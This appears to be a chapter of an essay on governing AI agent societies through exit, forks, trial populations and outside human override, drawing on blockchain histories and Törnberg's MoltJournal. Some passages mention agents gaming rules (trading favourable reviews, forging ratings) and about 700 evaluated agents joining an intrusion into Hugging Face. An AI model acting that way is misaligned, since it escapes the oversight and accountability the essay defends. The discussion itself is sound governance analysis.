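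Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Some rules start out immutable, but the players can make one mutable by unanimous vote and then amend it like any other. At first every change needs unanimity. After two rounds the requirement automatically falls to a simple majority, unless the players have already changed it. Founders could likewise set a high threshold that expires. This would protect the early members while they were few and leave later ones free to adapt, though the founders would still choose the expiry date.

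Ruan's own plan is similarly circular, because somebody has to design the institutions meant to supply its values. He lists partial remedies, including public participation in specifying the values, sunset clauses, built-in procedures for revising the values and outside standards bodies, but admits that "none fully dissolves the circularity". A sunset clause cannot, because somebody has to write it and somebody has to decide whether to renew the rule when it expires. If the amendment rule expired, nobody would have the authority to renew it.

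If Suber is right, the regress stops at what people accept, and no wording can replace their acceptance. The need for acceptance offers some protection in human societies, where an amendment has no effect if officials refuse to apply it. It offers less in an AI society, where developers can train agents to accept a rule and software can enforce it on those that don't. Refusal would then restrain the people in charge only if those who refused could act on it, for example by leaving, running their own copy of the system under different rules, or getting someone outside to overrule its managers.

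## Exit, forks, trial populations and outside override

Leaving, copying the system and appealing to an outside authority can all work without an amendment. Researchers can also test whether another rule works better by trying it on a separate population.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain, protest and vote, which he called voice. A publisher that dislikes ClawHub's policy can exit by moving its skills to another registry, or use voice by asking the foundation to change the policy.

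Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, and public money covered the financial losses. According to the Washington Monthly, Hirschman thought that those who run a "lazy monopoly" might even want to give their most uncomfortable critics a way out. The operators of a registry might likewise be glad to lose their most troublesome publishers if the others had nowhere to go.

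Hirschman later wrote that he had treated exit as generally costless, except where loyalty held people back. *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that leaders respond more to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all than when leaving is possible but difficult. If only the ten richest owners in a market can afford to move their agents, the remaining owners may lose their strongest allies. Making exit slightly easier could then make the market's managers less responsive.

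### What an agent needs in order to leave

Copying an agent's abilities to a new market is easy, but Gurney and Morstatter point out that this does not copy the agent's account or contractual history. Identity, memory, ownership and the right to payment can each belong to a different party. To leave without starting again, an agent or its operator needs an identity that the old market cannot cancel, records that strangers can verify, and control of its own assets.

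Suppose a registry raises its fee from 10 to 15 per cent, which costs a publisher with annual sales of $100,000 an extra $5,000 a year. If moving would lose the publisher $20,000 in sales while it rebuilt its ratings, the move would take four years to pay for itself. If the publisher could take its ratings along and moving cost only $1,000, it would take about ten weeks. The registry would know this and might never raise the fee.

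The old records also have to be credible in the new market. A registry could give agents it favours excellent ratings just before they leave. Gurney and Morstatter leave open which outside institutions must recognise an agent's position before its claims have any force. Portable records should include debts and bans as well as good ratings, because otherwise exit will mainly help agents that cheat.

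The operator, not the agent, usually decides whether an agent leaves. For example, the owner of an OpenClaw agent can connect it to another registry. This doesn't help an agent whose complaint is about its owner. But if agents had a right to leave on their own, they could leave the people who are supposed to be accountable for them, which would conflict with human oversight.

### Ethereum's split in 2016

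Berg and Berg (2020), in *Exit, voice, and forking*, describe forking as a third option besides exit and voice, in which a group leaves together and takes a modified copy of the institutions with it. The idea comes from open-source software, where anyone may copy a program and change it. In one study they cite of 566 forked programs, disagreement or lost trust accounted for only 4 of the 381 motives that researchers could identify. But in a study of 26 larger and more mature projects, 46 per cent of forks stemmed from governance problems or cultural differences. People may have more to fight over once a project is valuable, but the samples are too different to establish a trend.

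The best-known institutional forks happened on blockchains, which are records of transactions that many computers keep jointly. One blockchain, Ethereum, also runs programs. In April 2016 developers used it to launch The DAO, an investment fund that ran on code and attracted more than 18,000 investors. In June an attacker used a flaw in that code to drain over 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*.

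Ethereum's own software had worked as intended, so returning the money meant overriding a valid transaction. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that neither it nor any other single body could make that decision. The foundation looked to the community to decide, and holders voted in proportion to their ether. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that 87 per cent of the votes favoured the fork, but the votes represented only about a twentieth of all ether.

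On 20 July 2016, new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw it. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the record, had followed the change. Some of the others continued the old record as Ethereum Classic. In a declaration of independence, its supporters defended a record free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference".

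Anyone who held ether before the split now held the same amount on both chains. But the foundation put its resources into the altered chain, which kept the name Ethereum, as *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) announced. The dissenters kept the rule they cared about on the other chain, Ethereum Classic, but lost most of the society that had used it. Ethereum Classic has survived for ten years with an average of about 35,000 transactions a day, while Ethereum now handles more than a million.

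The split also meant that a payment signed for one chain could be valid on the other, so Buterin advised holders to move their coins into separate accounts. If an agent market forked, an owner who had authorised an agent to spend $500 might find two agents each entitled to spend $500. Before making the copy, the founders of a fork need to decide which permissions carry over.

### Bitcoin's dispute over block size

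Bitcoin's software adds transactions in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes, and it limited each block to one megabyte. Larger blocks would hold more payments but make it more expensive for ordinary users to store and check the whole record. Developers who wanted larger blocks launched Bitcoin XT in August 2015 and two more alternatives in 2016, but most of the network never adopted any of them.

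In May 2017, companies that claimed more than 80 per cent of Bitcoin's mining power backed a compromise called SegWit2x. It would first introduce SegWit, which made room for more transactions and still worked with old software, and then double the block limit to two megabytes. A group that wanted larger blocks split off on 1 August to form Bitcoin Cash. SegWit took effect on 24 August. According to Bitcoin Institute's *SegWit2x cancelled three days before activation* (2017), many developers, exchanges and users who ran their own copies of the software refused to support the larger limit.

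Six leaders of Segwit2x suspended the project on 8 November. In their email, quoted in full in *Segwit2x Final Steps* (Carvalho, 2017), they still argued for larger blocks but put "keeping the community together" first. Bitcoin's price rose by nearly 10 per cent within 24 hours, according to *Bitcoin Price Goes Bananas as Currency Avoids Split* (Roberts, 2017). The rise suggests that many holders had feared a split more than they wanted the upgrade, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

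Control of most of the mining power was therefore not enough to change Bitcoin's rules. In *The Blockchain Folk Theorem*, Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2019) model mining as a coordination game in which each miner wants to work on the chain that others will accept. In this model, the miners can all stay on one chain, but lasting splits are also possible. Bitcoin's miners could not count on exchanges and users to accept coins from a new chain, and without that acceptance their work would have earned them little.

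### What a fork cannot copy

When Ethereum and Bitcoin forked, the name stayed with the chain that most developers, exchanges and users supported, even though Ethereum's majority had changed the rules and Bitcoin's had kept them. Anyone can copy the code and the list of balances in an afternoon, but Berg and Berg argue that a fork's success also depends on which existing users move to it and whether it attracts new ones.

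Their example of a failed fork is New Australia, a socialist settlement in Paraguay that the journalist William Lane founded with a group of Australians in 1893. The settlers brought the habits and institutions of home and changed the ones they disliked. They soon quarrelled over Lane's leadership and his ban on alcohol, and in 1894 he left with his supporters to start another colony.

An agent society could copy more than these settlers could, because its members are software too. If a market of 1,000 agents forked, both copies could start with the same 1,000 agents and all their memories. But the number of customers would not double, so if each agent owed one delivery before the fork, there would then be 2,000 agents but only 1,000 deliveries to make and be paid for.

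A fork cannot double assets held outside the system either. When Ethereum changed its method of verifying transactions in 2022, some miners planned to continue the old version. Circle, which issues digital dollars backed by real ones, said it would support only the new version. It could not have honoured the digital dollars on both versions, since each dollar in its reserves could pay only one holder. Those on the old version remained in its record but were worthless.

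Forks become less common as networks grow, partly because businesses have invested in a particular version and want it to stay stable. *Disruptive Secession Displaced*, which traces the history of forks on the largest networks, finds that early writers saw forking as an easy and credible way to leave, but that it became less of an option as the networks matured.

The effect of growth on forking depends on how much members gain from the society's size. Suppose each member of a forum gains one point for every ten members, and 300 of its 1,000 members want a different rule. If they leave together, each one's benefit from size falls from 100 points to 30, so the new rule must be worth more than 70 points to each of them. If the forum grows to 10,000 and 3,000 want the new rule, it must be worth more than 700 points to each. But if nobody benefits from having more than 300 members, the dissenters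 lose nothing by leaving in either case. Growth can therefore make forking easier where members need only a moderate number of partners, as they might in a discussion forum, and harder where they need to reach everyone, as in a payment system.

Dissenters may not need to leave completely. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* describes groups that build a subsidiary network with its own rules on top of a larger one. Agents who disliked a registry's rules for settling disputes could likewise set up their own tribunal while still using the registry's identities. They would keep their customers, but the registry could still change the identity rules that the tribunal relied on.

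### Tezos, which upgrades itself by vote

The blockchain Tezos has a procedure for changing its software without a fork, which would split the network. Holders vote in proportion to their coins, usually through delegates, over five periods of about 14 days each, according to Tezos' *The Amendment (and Voting) Process*. If a proposal gets enough participation and a supermajority, the network installs the new software automatically. Nomadic Labs' *Tezos’ Ushuaia Upgrade Goes Live, Unlocking Greater Bandwidth for Data-Intensive Applications* (2026) announced the 21st upgrade on 30 June 2026, again without a fork. Nomadic Labs helped write the upgrade, so its praise for the process deserves less weight, but the number of upgrades is easy to check.

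The voters have also changed the voting procedure. According to Tezos' *History of amendments*, the Edo upgrade shortened the procedure's periods and added a fifth one, which gives people time to prepare before the new software takes over. The delay can also expose faults. In 2021, testing revealed problems with one planned feature, and the next upgrade went ahead without it.

Tezos shows that a system can revise its rules many times without losing its users. But someone with few coins has little influence, and each revision takes about ten weeks. For agents that interact a hundred times as fast as people, that is equivalent to about nineteen years. An agent society could vote faster, but the people affected would have less time to notice a mistake. A minority that keeps losing votes would also still need a way to leave.

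### Törnberg's trial populations

Exit and forks test a new rule on people and agents who have to live with the result. Törnberg proposes testing rules on matched populations first. Researchers would give two groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, vary only the rules, and compare what the groups achieve. They could also vary several rules at once to see whether two rules that each work alone cause trouble together. The number of societies needed grows quickly with the number of rules. Testing every combination of seven rules, each either on or off, takes 128 societies, or 1,280 runs if each is run ten times.

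Törnberg derives seven design principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science done by AI agents:

| Principle | How it might work in a journal run by agents |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers by making good decisions, and authors can appeal |
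| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and record their opinions before seeing anyone else's |
| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for repeating published studies and challenging their results |
| Human direction | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods |
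| Institutional learning | Researchers compare rules, watch for unintended habits, and revise the rules under human authority |

Institutional learning matters most for lock-in, because it treats the other six as guesses that may need correcting. Törnberg expects agents to find ways around rules that look sensible. For example, a credit system might produce worthless reviews, and rewarding editors for past performance might entrench the current editors.

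Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a non-profit journal where agents submit and review papers through a software interface. It applies all the principles except human direction and institutional learning. Its rules are in a numbered, machine-readable constitution, and a public log records what agents and editors do. Each agent has a lasting operator who is accountable for it, and the journal records which model produced each contribution. These features would let a researcher connect a change in the rules to a change in behaviour. Törnberg reports no results yet, and since he runs the journal, it would be good for others to analyse the log too.

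Törnberg wants researchers to measure what a population can do separately from whether it keeps to human aims and limits. A journal's agents could find more of the errors researchers planted in its papers while also learning to trade favourable reviews. Such experiments can show whether agents follow the aims they were given but, as he acknowledges, not whether those aims are legitimate.

### From a hundred agents to a million

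Nobody has shown that results from small trial populations carry over to large ones. In the naming game described earlier, agents agreed on a letter about as quickly in groups of 200 as in groups of 24, which is a little encouraging, but those agents had nothing to gain by cheating.

Small trials will miss rare behaviour. If one agent in 10,000 would discover how to forge ratings, a trial with 100 agents has about a 1 per cent chance of including such an agent. A society of a million would have about 100 of them, and they could teach the rest. Researchers would need about 30,000 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

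In a trial with a hundred agents, each can remember how the other 99 have behaved, but in a market of a million, most of an agent's partners will be strangers. A rule that relies on personal reputation could therefore work in the trial and fail in the real market. Trial populations also lack the owners, customers and lobbyists who would defend a rule once they profited from it, so trials are more useful for testing whether a rule works than whether people could later get rid of it.

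Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by repeating a trial with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. If a rule's benefit shrank as the population grew, they would have a reason not to use it for a million. A growing market could also keep part of its population under the old rule for comparison. Researchers would need to update the results of either test when owners switched to new models, because the best way to organise a team has differed between models. If the agents were digital minds, running thousands of societies under rules that researchers expected to fail could be a serious wrong.

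### Final human authority

A trial can show that a rule is bad, but someone still needs the power to replace it. Törnberg argues that people should keep the final say over an AI society's collective aims, its priorities and the risks it may take, while agents decide how to carry out their tasks. He reasons that agents can cooperate well without having good aims. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation cooperated very effectively, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

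This authority depends on the accountable operators and records that Törnberg wants for every agent, since without them there is nobody to give orders to or hold liable. Somebody must also be able to suspend an agent, a function or the whole society while people investigate. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) add that people should record each agent's objectives in advance, so that responsibility for a delegated decision can be traced back to a human, and that humans should lead the audits.

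This is difficult because agents act much faster than people can review their actions, so the usual answer is to have software supervise them. Almeida and colleagues worry that each added layer of software leaves less room for human decisions. They favour several centres of authority that can experiment locally, with constant documentation and human supervision. Some automation is probably unavoidable, because a person cannot read a million messages a day, but the people in charge can still decide what the software flags and what happens next.

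Dependence is a more serious problem. Suppose a fault in a young payment market could cause $100 million of harm, and suspending the market would cost $1 million. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent. If businesses come to rely on the market so much that suspending it would cost $50 million, the chance must be above 50 per cent, and regulators may wait until the harm has happened. If the possible harm grows as fast as the cost of suspension, the threshold stays at 1 per cent. Regulators can keep the cost down by requiring businesses to maintain a backup and practise using it, as hospitals do with generators.

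The power to overrule an entire AI society would also attract people who want to use it for their own ends. A company might persuade a regulator to suspend its competitors' agents, or a government might redirect agents to help it stay in power. Dividing the power among separate bodies would help. One body could suspend agents for a few days, a court would have to approve any longer suspension, and only a legislature could change the society's aims. Törnberg himself says human authority must be accountable to those it affects.

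That requirement becomes awkward if agents are digital minds with interests, because they would be among those affected. Törnberg's principle of human direction would then conflict with his demand for accountability, since the agents would live permanently under an authority in which they had no say. Suspension could also harm them, even if someone preserved and later restarted them. These claims are a strong reason not to make final human authority permanent, and to say in advance what evidence would require people to share it. They do not show that people should give it up now, while nobody knows which systems have interests, if any do.

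### How the four compare

| | Speed | Main cost | Who can use it | How it fails as the society grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Days, if records are portable | Lost ratings, contracts and customers | Mostly operators | No alternative is large enough to be worth joining |
| Fork | Hours to copy, perhaps years to settle | Divided users and rival claims to the same assets | Groups with access to the code and records | Outside partners recognise only one copy |
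| Trial population | Days to months | Computing power and possible harm to test agents | Researchers and rule-makers | Small trials miss rare behaviour and outside interests |
| Outside override | Minutes if people have prepared, months if courts must decide | Interrupted services | Governments, owners or whoever else holds the authority | Suspension becomes too expensive, and the authority more tempting to capture |

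The times are rough judgements, since nobody has tried all four on a large agent society. Exit is the best protection against a registry that treats a few members badly, because an ordinary publisher can leave without persuading anyone else. It does little about harm to outsiders. If a market's agents are defrauding pensioners, only an outside authority can stop the fraud, because the pensioners are not members who could leave, and the fraud would continue after honest agents left.

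Override and exit can also work against each other. If operators can move their agents to another country within an hour, a regulator's order to suspend the agents may achieve little. But if the regulator can forbid the move, operators lose their main protection against abuse by the regulator. A reasonable compromise would let operators leave at any time except during an investigation, and would limit how long an investigation can last.

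Growth will not affect exit, forks, trial populations and outside override equally, and founders have some control over how much it affects each. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* argues that how much people lose by leaving a network depends partly on the institutions they choose. A registry that promises today to let publishers take their ratings elsewhere gives up little while most ratings are only a few months old. In five years, the same promise would mean giving up much of its power to raise fees.
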